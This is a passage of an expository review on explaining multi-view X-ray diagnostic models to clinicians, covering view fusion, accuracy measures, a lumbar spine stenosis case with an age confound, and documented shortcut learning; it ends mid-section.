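# Explaining X-ray diagnoses made from several views: what clinicians need from a model

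## How a model diagnoses from several X-ray views

A multi-view model uses machine learning to make one diagnosis from two or more X-ray images of the same patient. Hospitals routinely take X-rays in sets, such as two of the chest, four in breast screening (two of each breast), or several of an injured wrist. The model usually returns a diagnosis and a probability. An explanation is anything else the software shows a clinician as a reason for that diagnosis. One example is a heatmap, a colour overlay marking the image regions that a method scores as influential. The evidence partly conflicts on whether physicians need such reasons and whether the reasons improve anyone's decisions. Both questions depend on how the model gets from the images to the diagnosis.

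### What one image hides

When an X-ray beam crosses the body, tissue absorbs part of it, and each point on the detector records how much got through along one straight line. The image keeps height and width but loses depth, so a rib, a blood vessel and a tumour that lie on the same line merge into one shade of grey. Radiologists recover some of the depth by taking another view, an image with the beam running in a different direction.

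The usual pair of chest X-rays is a frontal view (beam between front and back) and a lateral view (beam from side to side). *Digital Tomosynthesis as a Problem-Solving Technique to Confirm or Exclude Pulmonary Lesions* lists the "hidden areas" where overlying anatomy can conceal a small lesion: the tops of the lungs, the lung roots, the zone behind the heart and the zone beside the diaphragm. The lateral view reveals some of what these areas hide. According to *PLUTO*, a paper on children's lateral chest images, it shows enlarged lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, disease behind the heart or breastbone, and disease at the back of the lower lobes more reliably than the frontal view does. *Pulmonary fibrosis on the lateral chest radiograph* reports that some lung scarring can be identified only in the space behind the breastbone. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric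 tuberculosis*, Hernanz-Lobo, Gómez-Valverde and colleagues (2025) found that adding the lateral view raised the share of confirmed tuberculosis cases that expert readers flagged from 39.1% to 53.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

Breast screening uses a craniocaudal (CC) view, taken from above, and a mediolateral oblique (MLO) view, taken at about 45 degrees from the upper inner side. Lumps at different heights along the same vertical line leave the same mark on the CC view but appear in different places on the MLO view. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9–38% of breast cancers may show in only one view. In *PB.19. Distortion conspicuity and cancer detection* (George, Muscat and colleagues, 2014), three readers found 75% of confirmed tissue distortions on the CC view and 64% on the MLO view, but they also raised more false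 alarms on the CC view.

The wrist has eight small bones that overlap from almost any direction. A crack shows best when the beam runs along it, and a fragment that has shifted towards the palm can look aligned from the front. Radiographers therefore take frontal and lateral views, and often oblique ones.

For flexion and extension images of the spine, the patient moves instead of the beam. Each image shows the spine in one pose, bent forward (flexion) or backward (extension). A vertebra can be in line when the patient stands upright but slide over the one below when the patient bends. No single image shows this movement, so a model has to compare poses to find it, as the lumbar spine model in the next section does with three poses.

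### From images to a diagnosis

Most multi-view models have an encoder, a fusion step and a classifier. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into numbers called features, which record patterns such as edges, textures and shapes. The fusion step combines the features from all the views. The classifier turns the combined features into a probability for each diagnosis.

Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2025), in *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification*, built a chest model that follows this plan closely. They trained one encoder on chest images of every view, then tuned one copy on frontal images and another on lateral images. Each encoder produces a grid of features arranged by position in the image. A transformer (a network in which every part of the input can influence every other part) combines the grids with the reason for the examination and the patient's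 vital signs. A classifier then gives probabilities for 26 findings. The model accepts up to four images per examination, in any mix of frontal and lateral.

The model in *Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space* (2026) uses a much simpler form of fusion. It averages the features of the frontal images, averages those of the lateral images, and adds the two results with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4. This takes little compute and works with any number of images, but the sum no longer shows which view a feature came from.

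Joining the features end to end (concatenation) preserves which view each feature came from. *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment* describes a mammography model that does this: the classifier receives the CC features followed by the MLO features and can learn separate weights for each. However, each view must always be in the same position. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, worked with chest examinations in which the labels "first" and "second" reflected only the order of the image files. They therefore also trained one model on randomly swapped images and another whose output cannot depend on order. Both did about as well as the fixed-order model.

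Attention is the most flexible of the common methods. The network compares each small patch of the frontal view with every patch of the lateral view, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted lateral features to the frontal patch. *Less Is More?* (2026) applies attention in both directions, so that each view can modify the other before the model combines them. A model can also fuse the views before any encoding, by taking the raw images as a single input. *Machine-Learning Based Detection of Coronary Artery Calcification Using Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2025) reports that this approach scored somewhat lower than the frontal image alone.

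The alternative to all of these is late fusion, which scores each view separately and then combines the scores. Suppose the frontal view shows a faint round shadow that could be a tumour or a vessel seen end-on, and the lateral view shows another faint shadow at the same height. Each view might score 0.4 on its own, so their average would also be 0.4. A model that fuses features can in principle learn that two faint shadows at the same height are stronger evidence than either alone.

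A model that receives both views together may fail to learn how they relate. *Self-Supervised Multiview Xray Matching* (Dabboussi, Huard and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on pairs of views of the elbow, forearm, hand and wrist. One view gave the right answer in 73.3% of cases, late fusion in 78.7%, and a transformer that received the features of both views together in 75.8%. The transformer could relate the two images but apparently had not learned which parts corresponded.

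### Matching points between views

Each point in an X-ray corresponds to a line through the body, which appears as a strip in a view from the side. A point in one view therefore matches many points in the other, and vice versa. In two ordinary photographs of a building, by contrast, a window corner in one matches a single point in the other.

Dabboussi and colleagues obtained training examples for this problem from three-dimensional CT scans. They computed two artificial X-ray images from each scan. Since they knew where every small cube of tissue landed in both images, they could fill in a table $C$ whose entry for a pair of patches is high when the two patches contain the same tissue. They generated 207,600 such examples from 175 scans, with no manual labelling, and trained a network to predict the table from the images alone. On real X-rays, after some further training, the network recovered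 87% of the matches that people had marked. A matching method designed for ordinary photographs, adapted and retrained on the same images, recovered 18%. The test on real X-rays used only about a hundred pairs of images, with three marked matches in each.

Dabboussi and colleagues then used the matches for diagnosis. Attention normally computes the similarity of patches as $QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$, where $Q$ and $K$ hold the patches' features and $d$ is the number of features per patch. They added $\alpha C$ to this, where $\alpha$ is a learned number, to push attention towards patches that share tissue. Together with the earlier training on matching, this raised accuracy from 75.8% to 80.6%. The gain over plain late fusion was smaller, about two points, both here and on a second, private collection of limb X-rays.

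Both mammography views roughly preserve the depth of tissue, measured from the nipple towards the chest wall. Du, Chen and Dvornek (2025), in *Geometry-Guided Local Alignment for Multi-View Visual Language Pre-Training in Mammography*, therefore matched each patch in one view with the whole strip at the same depth in the other, and used attention to find the relevant part of the strip. The depths match only roughly because the MLO view is tilted and includes the chest muscle, and because the machine compresses the breast in a different direction for each view, which moves the tissue. Du and colleagues cut out the muscle and rotated the image. *MammoFlow* (2026) describes a search for the rotation and sideways shift that make the two images most alike.

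In *GIIM*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026) avoided matching lesions between the CC and MLO views because they considered the matches too uncertain. They instead averaged the features of all lesions within each view before combining the views. Geometry helps even less when the spine is imaged in different poses, because the bones move between images and a model must recognise each vertebra again.

### How to measure accuracy

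The measures used from here on come from a simple count. Take an invented example of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 80 | 90 |
| Model clears the patient | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all patients it classifies correctly, here 890 of 1,000, or 89%. Even with these figures, only 80 of the 170 patients flagged are diseased, because healthy patients far outnumber diseased ones.

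A model produces a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it flags a patient. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at the cut-off in use. *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Offline CNN Framework Utilizing Multi-View Chest X-Rays* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for a model tested in Nepal, with a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 68%.

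The term "multi-view" in that paper's title could also mislead readers, because the network takes in one image at a time and only 4% of the test examinations were lateral. Its figures therefore provide no evidence about combining views.

### What a second view adds

Several recent studies have compared one view with two while keeping the rest of the set-up similar.

| Study | Images | Measure | One view | Two views |
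|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan and colleagues | Chest, 26 findings | AUROC | 0.837 | 0.859 |
| Shahid and Iqbal | Chest, 5 findings | AUROC | 0.643 | 0.694 |
| *Machine-Learning Based Detection of Coronary Artery Calcification* | Synthetic chest images | AUROC | 0.735 | 0.740 |
| Du and colleagues | Breast, level of suspicion | AUROC | 0.633 | 0.660 |
| Tran and colleagues | Breast, level of suspicion | Accuracy | 62.6% | 71.2% |
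| Dabboussi and colleagues | Elbow, forearm, hand, wrist | Accuracy | 73.3% | 80.6% |

Every row shows a gain, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The difference for coronary calcification was not statistically significant. In Shahid and Iqbal's study, the uncertainty ranges for one and two images overlap, and nobody had verified that the second image was a lateral view. The large gain in the *GIIM* row comes partly from the method of fusion, since a plain two-layer network given the same features reached 67.5%. The one-view percentages in that study also do not correspond to whole numbers of its 163 test samples, so Tran and colleagues seem to have calculated them on a different basis.

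In the limb study, late fusion raised accuracy by more than five points but sensitivity only from 65.4% to 67.4%. With matching, sensitivity reached 74.4%, which is the more useful improvement for fractures that a tired doctor might overlook.

How much a view adds depends on the finding. Du and colleagues found a gain of almost three points (on a scale of 100) in judging how suspicious a mammogram looks, but less than half a point in judging breast density, which looks much the same from both directions. Models not trained to relate the two views gained less on suspicion from the same averaging of scores, between 0.3 and 1.8 points. For a disease in which a ligament along the back of the spinal canal turns to bone, *Development and multicenter external validation of a deep learning model* reports an AUROC of 0.970 from the lateral chest view alone and 0.930 from the frontal. An early study,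 *Do Lateral Views Help Automated Chest X-ray Predictions?* (Bertrand, Hashir and Cohen, 2019), found the lateral view better than the frontal view for 8 of 56 labels and equal for 21. Using both views together did not automatically help at that time. Sloan and colleagues' result suggests that better fusion has since changed this, at least for large chest collections.

Adding a second view seems to help a model more than adding a third. *Patient-specific multimodal learning with multi-view contrastive alignment for chest X-ray report generation* compares one, two and three views on 237 examinations. A score for how well the generated report matched the radiologist's on 14 kinds of finding rose from 0.416 with one view to 0.468 with two, and was 0.464 with three.

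A second view can also help a model less than a line of text does. When Sloan and colleagues added the reason for the examination to their two-view model, AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.903, twice the gain from the second view. In Shahid and Iqbal's data, the reason for the examination alone predicted the findings better than two images did (0.749 against 0.694). Their image encoder had never been trained on X-rays, so this comparison probably overstates the text's advantage. Still, when a model receives both text and images, its diagnosis may depend mainly on the text, which a heatmap of the images cannot show.

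### When a view is missing or badly taken

A model may not get every view, because patients refuse an image, files get corrupted, and many clinics take only a frontal chest view. Tran and colleagues measured how a missing view affected their mammography model. With both views, it classified 116 of the 163 test samples correctly (71.2%). Without the CC view, it got 100 right (61.4%), about the same as a model built for the MLO view alone. When they also removed the CC view from half of the training samples, accuracy without that view rose to 66.3%, but accuracy on complete pairs fell to 65.0%. With so few samples, each figure is uncertain by several points, but the trade-off is plausible because a model trained to work without a view learns to rely on it less.

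Developers handle a missing view in several ways. A model that averages features can use just the view it has. Other models insert a row of zeros or, as in *Less Is More?*, a placeholder learned during training. Another option is to generate the missing image from the existing one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Mammogram View Translation with Column-Aware and Implicit 3D Conditional Diffusion*, report that such synthetic views improved the classification of cancers from a single view. *Integrating AI for Human-Centric Breast Cancer Diagnostics* (2025) rejects this approach because generation can introduce unrealistic information, and uses zeros instead. The objection is stronger when the model must also explain its diagnosis, because a heatmap on a generated view would point a physician to tissue that no machine imaged.

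Poor positioning is harder to notice than a missing file. *Automated Assessment of Breast Positioning Quality in Screening Mammography* gives the criteria for an adequate MLO view, which include that the chest muscle must reach down to the level of the nipple, the nipple must appear in profile, and no skin folds may be present. Chotai and colleagues list poor positioning among the reasons human readers miss cancers. It causes a further problem for a multi-view model, because a rotated or cut-off image also disrupts the alignment on which matching depends. Du and colleagues randomly distorted the alignment of their training images to make the model more tolerant of misalignment.

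### What there is to explain

Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024) complained in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that researchers in the field call methods "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word means. Three distinctions remove much of the confusion.

A post hoc explanation is computed by a separate method after the prediction, for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. Most heatmaps are post hoc. A model is interpretable by design if it computes its prediction from parts that a person can inspect. Late fusion by averaging is a limited example. If the frontal view scores 0.9 and the lateral view scores 0.3, a physician can see that the final 0.6 is their average, but not how the model computed either score.

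Explanations also differ in scope. Some explain why the model flagged a particular patient, and others explain what the model relies on in general. The fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 mentioned above are of the second kind. They are the same for every patient, so a physician cannot use them to tell which view determined the diagnosis in a given case.

The most important distinction is between faithful explanations, which reflect what the model used, and plausible ones, which look right to a clinician. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, points out that an explanation can be either one without being the other. For example, some models have detected collapsed lungs by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. A heatmap that highlighted the drain would be faithful but implausible. If it highlighted the edge of the lung instead, it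 would look right but misrepresent what the model used, and nobody could tell that from the heatmap alone.

When a model uses several views, an explanation can address which view mattered, which region in it mattered, and whether the views agree. Only the question of region applies to a single-image model. The usual way to show which regions mattered is a heatmap for each view.

Removing one view and measuring how far the probability moves is not a reliable test of how much that view mattered. As the missing-view results show, a model trained only on complete pairs may do badly when one view is blank, so the change reflects both the lost information and the model's trouble handling a missing view. The model's internal weights are no safer a guide, since the classifier can amplify a view that received a low weight or ignore one that received a high weight.

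A physician can partly check by eye whether two views agree. If the heatmaps on a CC and an MLO view mark spots at very different distances from the nipple, the model has probably not found the same lesion in both, even allowing for compression. Disagreement does not prove an error, though, because many cancers show in only one view. A useful explanation would distinguish a view that hides the lesion from one that shows normal tissue where the lesion should be. When the patient is X-rayed in different poses, the finding is the difference between the images, so the explanation has to show what moved.

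## A worked case: three postures of the lumbar spine

In lumbar spinal stenosis, the canal that carries the nerves through the lower back becomes too narrow, and the patient's back and leg pain typically worsens with walking. Doctors normally confirm the diagnosis with MRI, which shows the canal directly. An X-ray shows only changes that tend to accompany the narrowing, such as flattened discs, bony spurs and worn facet joints (the small joints at the back of the spine). But MRI is expensive and many clinics have no scanner, so a model that could pick out likely cases from X-rays would be useful.

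Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-pose-based convolutional neural network model*, built such a model from lateral images in three poses (neutral, flexion and extension). They report heatmaps, a test at a second hospital and the patients' ages. The ages suggest a problem that would be hard to see in the heatmaps. A single study can show how such a problem arises and why it might go unnoticed, but not how common such problems are.

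### Building the model

Park and colleagues selected adults who had a lateral X-ray and then an MRI scan between 2005 and 2017. They labeled the patients using radiologists' MRI reports. Patients with reports of severe central stenosis formed the stenosis group, and those whose reports noted no stenosis or did not mention it formed the comparison group. After excluding patients with implants or an incomplete set of images, they had 3,831 patients, with 1,980 in the stenosis group and 1,851 in the comparison group.

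These labels have some weaknesses. The MRI could follow the X-ray by almost five years, long enough for the canal to narrow, and a report that does not mention stenosis does not firmly rule it out. The study also left out everyone with mild or moderate stenosis, which makes the task easier than the one a clinic faces. Park and colleagues defend this exclusion by arguing that even doctors reading MRI scans disagree about where mild ends and moderate begins.

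The model has one encoder per pose. Park and colleagues first trained each encoder to detect stenosis from its own pose alone. They then fixed the weights of all three, joined the encoders' features end to end, and trained a small classifier on the result. Each encoder therefore learned only what was useful in a single image. The classifier could in principle compare the poses, but it was not specifically trained to measure how far a vertebra had moved. Park and colleagues used three poses partly to capture movement, but they also hoped the extra images would help the model discount bowel gas, calcified blood vessels and other distractions that can mislead it in any one image.

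They tried four standard networks as encoders. The results below are for ResNet50, the one that did best at the second hospital.

### Accuracy at two hospitals

| | Original data, held-out patients | Same hospital, later patients | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 766 | 199 | 200 |
| AUROC, three poses | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.795 |
| AUROC, neutral only | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.769 |
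| AUROC, flexion only | 0.882 | 0.896 | 0.773 |
| AUROC, extension only | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.742 |
| Sensitivity, three poses | 85.0% | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Specificity, three poses | 83.3% | 87.7% | 40.4% |

At the original hospital, the three-pose model scored about 0.02 higher than the best single-pose model, a gain similar to what a second view added in several of the chest and breast studies. At the other hospital, every version of the model did much worse. The three-pose model still scored highest there, but its lead over the neutral and flexion models was not statistically significant. With a different encoder, VGG19, the neutral model scored slightly higher than the three-pose model (0.776 against 0.772).

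Park and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 0.782 to 0.808 for the AUROC of 0.795. This range is too narrow for a test on 200 patients and probably reflects only the variation between repeated training runs. A standard approximation puts the uncertainty from the choice of patients at about 0.06 in either direction. That is too small to explain the drop from 0.91, but it could explain the differences between poses at the second hospital.

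With a specificity of 40.4%, the model flagged about 60 of the 100 patients without stenosis. Moving the cut-off would trade some of these false alarms for missed cases, but it would not restore the AUROC.

### What the figures would mean in a clinic

Half of the patients in the second hospital's test had severe stenosis. If a clinic used the model on 1,000 patients and 10% had severe stenosis (an assumed figure), then with the second hospital's sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag 93 of the 100 patients with it and about 536 of the 900 without. Only 93 of the 629 flagged patients, or about 15%, would have severe stenosis. The corresponding figure in the paper is 61%, because the condition was much more common among the test patients. Even with the accuracy measured on the original data, the model would correctly flag 85 of the clinic's patients and wrongly flag about 150, so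 36% of those flagged would have severe stenosis.

The model looks somewhat better for deciding who can skip an MRI scan. It would clear about 371 patients, only 7 of whom would have severe stenosis. This could help where scanners are scarce, although the other 629 would still need a scan. The calculation assumes that the 900 have no stenosis. In a real clinic, some would have mild or moderate stenosis, and the study doesn't show how the model classifies such patients.

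Park and colleagues call the model's performance "insufficient for clinical use", but they also present the model as a potential screening tool that offers "an explainable rationale for its prediction". A physician with 629 alarms, most of them false, would want a way to tell which were correct.

### The heatmaps and two patients

The rationale consists of three heatmaps per patient, one for each pose. Park and colleagues made them with Grad-CAM, a common post hoc method that a later section explains. The three encoders produced features of very different sizes, so the team rescaled the features within each encoder and then across all three poses. This was meant to show which pose mattered as well as which region, so a brighter patch in flexion than in neutral should mean that the flexion image had more influence. The heatmaps do not show what moved, because each one only marks places in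 a single image.

The paper illustrates the maps with two patients, one of them a 78-year-old woman without stenosis. The neutral and flexion models each misclassified her as having it, and their maps marked several levels of the spine and some irrelevant regions. Park and colleagues suggest that the top of her hip bone, which overlapped the lowest lumbar vertebra in those images, may have looked like stenosis. The three-pose model correctly classified her as not having stenosis.

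The other was a 71-year-old woman with stenosis. The neutral model detected the stenosis and marked the nerve opening between the fourth and fifth lumbar vertebrae (L4/5), but it also marked the sacrum, the bone below the lumbar spine. The flexion model detected it too, but put more weight on the sacrum than on L4/5. The extension model missed it. The three-pose model detected it, and its maps marked L4/5.

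These cases make it plausible that three poses can correct the errors of one. However, Park and colleagues chose both cases, and the three-pose model was right in both. Neither is one of the false alarms from the second hospital, where a physician would most need help. The explanation about the hip bone is a guess from looking at the heatmaps. The model outputs one probability for the whole patient and no spinal level, so "L4/5" is a person's reading of the heatmap.

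Park and colleagues warn that their maps sometimes marked different lesions in different poses even when the diagnosis was correct. A physician would then have to work out whether the patient had disease at several levels or the model had reached the right answer partly for the wrong reasons.

### The difference in age

In the original data, patients with stenosis had a mean age of 69 and those without had a mean age of 49. Age is therefore a confound, and a model could score well on these data by recognising an old spine. At the second hospital, both groups had a mean age of 69.

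A rough calculation shows how well. If the ages in each group follow a bell curve, the AUROC from age alone is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{69.2-49.2}{\sqrt{11.2^2+15.8^2}}\right)\approx\Phi(1.03)\approx 0.85,$$

where 11.2 and 15.8 are the standard deviations of the two groups' ages and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Someone who knew the patients' ages and never looked at an X-ray would thus score about 0.85 on the original data, and about 0.5 at the second hospital. This makes the model's 0.914 much less impressive. On the other hand, age can hardly account for the 0.795 at the second hospital, so the model had learned something about stenosis too.

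Cho, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Spine age estimation using deep learning in lateral spine radiographs*, trained a network to estimate age from such images. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with true age among 2,063 hospital patients. In their examples of spines that looked old for the patient's age, the heatmaps highlighted vertebral fractures, surgical implants, and calcium in the aorta together with worn vertebrae and discs.

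Park and colleagues suspect that their model relied on age-related appearance. They report that at the original hospital it raised many false alarms in older patients without stenosis and missed many younger patients who had it. They also suggest that the model may have done poorly at the second hospital because sharper images there shifted its scores. The two hospitals differed in both respects, so the test cannot separate the causes. However, sharper images at the second hospital would not explain errors that already followed age at the original one. Measuring the AUROC within narrow age bands at the original hospital would be a simple check for reliance on age.

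Sex may be another confound. Women made up 60% of the stenosis group in the original data and 42% of the comparison group. Park and colleagues report this difference as not significant (p = 0.08), which seems to be a mistake, since chance would almost never produce an 18-point gap among 3,831 patients. The proportions were nearly equal at the second hospital.

Age is not clearly a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Stenosis is more common in older people, and a flattened disc is evidence of both age and stenosis. But physicians already know the patient's age and take it into account. If the model predicts stenosis mostly because the spine looks old, a physician who treats the prediction as independent evidence counts age twice. Such a model would also be least reliable for young patients with stenosis and old patients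 without it, where a second opinion could be most valuable.

### What a physician could have learned from the heatmaps

Park and colleagues did not test the model or its heatmaps with clinicians, so we can only reason about what a physician would have made of them.

A heatmap could expose an age cue that lies away from the spinal canal. If it marked calcium in the aorta, which runs in front of the spine, a physician would have good reason to distrust a positive result. The marks on the sacrum in the single-pose maps are a similar warning. But many signs of age in the spine appear in the discs and facet joints, where a physician would also look for signs of stenosis. A bright patch over the L4/5 disc looks the same whether the network associates that disc's appearance with a narrow canal or with old age, so the map could mark the right location and still give false reassurance.

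The age problem also appears as a pattern across patients. To find it, a physician who sees one heatmap at a time would have to follow up many alarms with MRI and notice that the false ones were mostly in older people. The mean ages of the two groups are enough to raise the same suspicion before anyone computes a heatmap.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) supports this pessimism. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained two models at one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped identify wrong decisions. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011.

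For one of the models, the relationship reversed. At the training hospital, its more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were more often right. A physician who had learned at one hospital which maps to trust could have been misled at the other. Among this model's positive findings in Hanoi, 57% were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the most confident scores reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. The measure is crude, and a radiologist might notice things it misses. But a spine model that estimates age from the discs would easily pass a test of this kind, because its heatmaps would fall on the spine.

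Heatmaps may be more useful for auditing a model over a whole dataset. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare three models: the one under audit, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspect attribute. They divide the images into regions, rank the regions by their importance to each model across all test patients, and measure how closely the rankings agree. The audited model may be using the attribute if its ranking is closer to the attribute model's than the balanced model's ranking is. They tested this with sex as the attribute, including on chest X-rays. The measures changed with how strongly sex and disease were correlated in the training data.

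For the stenosis model, an auditor would need one network trained on patients of matched ages and another trained to estimate age. The result would still be a correlation, and probably hard to interpret if age and stenosis show in the same discs. Anyone with enough age-balanced data to train the first network might also do better to use that network instead of the original model.

### Other designs for the same problem

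Suzuki, Kokabu and Yamada (2024), in *Deep learning-based detection of lumbar spinal canal stenosis using convolutional neural networks*, reduced the age problem by comparing discs from the same patients. All of the patients had surgery for stenosis. The team cropped four disc levels from each patient's lateral X-ray and trained a model to distinguish the levels that surgeons had operated on from those they had not operated on. Two discs from the same person are the same age, so the model cannot use age to tell them apart. The cropping also removed most of the surrounding image, where a model might find irrelevant cues.

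This model reached an AUROC of 0.90 on later patients at the same hospital and 0.89 at two other hospitals, with no sign of the drop that Park and colleagues saw. However, the test at the other hospitals had only 25 patients. Surgeons also operate on some levels more often than others, so a model that recognises a level by its shape could use the level as a shortcut. Suzuki and colleagues left out the lowest disc partly for this reason, but the concern applies to some extent to the other four. Since every patient had stenosis somewhere, the study also does not show how many false alarms the model would raise in people without the disease.

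Later work has not settled what the bending images add. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on the Management of Lumbar Degenerative Pathology*, a 2025 review, notes that most stenosis models use MRI. *Deep Learning for Predicting Lumbar Instability Using Neutral Lateral Lumbar Radiographs* describes a model that predicts abnormal movement between vertebrae from the neutral image alone, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it caught only 61% of unstable spines. Its performance was consistent across age groups, a check that would have been useful for the three-pose model. A clinical study of slipped vertebrae, *Is flexion-extension imaging necessary for surgical decision-making in degenerative lumbar spondylolisthesis?* (2026), favours an MRI scan taken lying down plus an X-ray taken standing up over flexion and extension images.

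Where movement matters, a model can measure it directly. *Sagittal intervertebral rotational motion* (2022) describes a network that locates landmarks on the neck vertebrae in flexion, neutral and extension images and calculates how far each vertebra rotates relative to the next. The network performed about as well as radiologists. A physician can check such an angle by drawing lines on the same images, but cannot check a patch of colour this way.

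## Why a physician needs the reasons, and the case against requiring them

A physician can check a measured angle but not a probability given alone. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists three difficulties for a physician who has only the model's answer: bias or bad reasoning may go unnoticed, a disagreement with the model is hard to resolve, and the physician may have no justification for accepting the result. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin adds a fourth, that the physician cannot tell how to combine the answer with information the model never received. All four support demanding reasons, though not always the same kind.

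### Catching the model's errors

The argument from errors has three premises:

1. A model can base a diagnosis on something other than signs of the disease.
2. Its accuracy on test patients may not reveal this.
3. A physician who sees the model's reasons can notice it.

If all three hold, physicians who see the reasons will catch errors they would otherwise miss. Studies of X-ray models strongly support the first two.

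In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model trained on both reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two places, and 0.815 at the third, in Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the model scored only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients when each group was tested alone.

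Pooling the hospitals raised the score because the hospital itself predicts pneumonia in these data. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore gives an AUROC of 0.861, even with no information about the lungs. A network can easily tell the hospitals apart. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. When they made pneumonia equally common at both hospitals, the pneumonia model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test patients. When they made it roughly ten times as common at one hospital, the model's score rose on its own test patients but not in Indiana.

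In 2020, many teams built COVID-19 detectors from collections that took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to find out what the models relied on. One of their collections combined 408 positive images from journal figures and websites with negative images from the NIH. On images from other hospitals, the models lost half of their predictive performance.

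Heatmaps often highlighted the letters that label the left or right side of the image, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches, at most four had as large an effect.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on images from familiar sources and poor accuracy on images from new ones. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published detectors took their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five, so a model could succeed by telling children from adults. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the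 generalizability* describes a model that learned to detect whether the patient was lying down, which is more common among sicker patients. Multi-view models are at particular risk because patients too ill to stand often have only a frontal image, so a model could learn to treat a missing lateral view as a sign of disease.

Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer* reports that researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, analysed more than 25,000 knee X-rays. They trained networks to predict which patients avoided refried beans or beer. Medical Independent (2025) gives AUROCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes such results to hidden differences, for example between clinics and X-ray machines. Attempts to remove these differences had little success because the networks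 then used others.

Newer models have the same weakness, though perhaps not always to the same degree. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to chest X-rays with no reported disease. In all four models tested, the added disease changed the predictions for other diseases. In one model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised patients' predictions by 20 to 58 percentiles for every other disease tested. The generator may have caused part of this, since it often enlarged the heart as well.

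*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that models can use heart-monitor cables as a sign of atelectasis, the loss of air from part or all of a lung. For pneumothorax, air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall, the classic shortcut is the chest drain mentioned earlier. An older model scored 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on those without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap in a newer model, 0.840 against 0.812. However, their drain labels are doubtful, because the label missed a drain in three of the five images they inspected.

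The third premise is much weaker. No physician in these studies discovered a shortcut from the reasons for one patient's diagnosis. Researchers found the shortcuts by comparing hospitals, altering images or measuring accuracy in separate groups, and the age difference in the lumbar spine study also appears only when patients are compared. Heatmaps did prompt DeGrave and colleagues to test the side markers, and a physician might recognise a marker too. But Achara and colleagues point out that networks can also use cues that people cannot see. Even specialists mostly know shortcuts from their effects. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the phenomenon as established but says the mechanism inside the networks is not. The documented shortcuts are therefore a strong argument for auditing a model before anyone uses it, but a weaker one for showing reasons to every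 physician.

### Settling a disagreement

If a model reports a fracture and the physician sees none, one of them is wrong. Their average accuracy does not show which one is wrong in this case, so the physician needs the model's reasons if those reasons can reveal the error.

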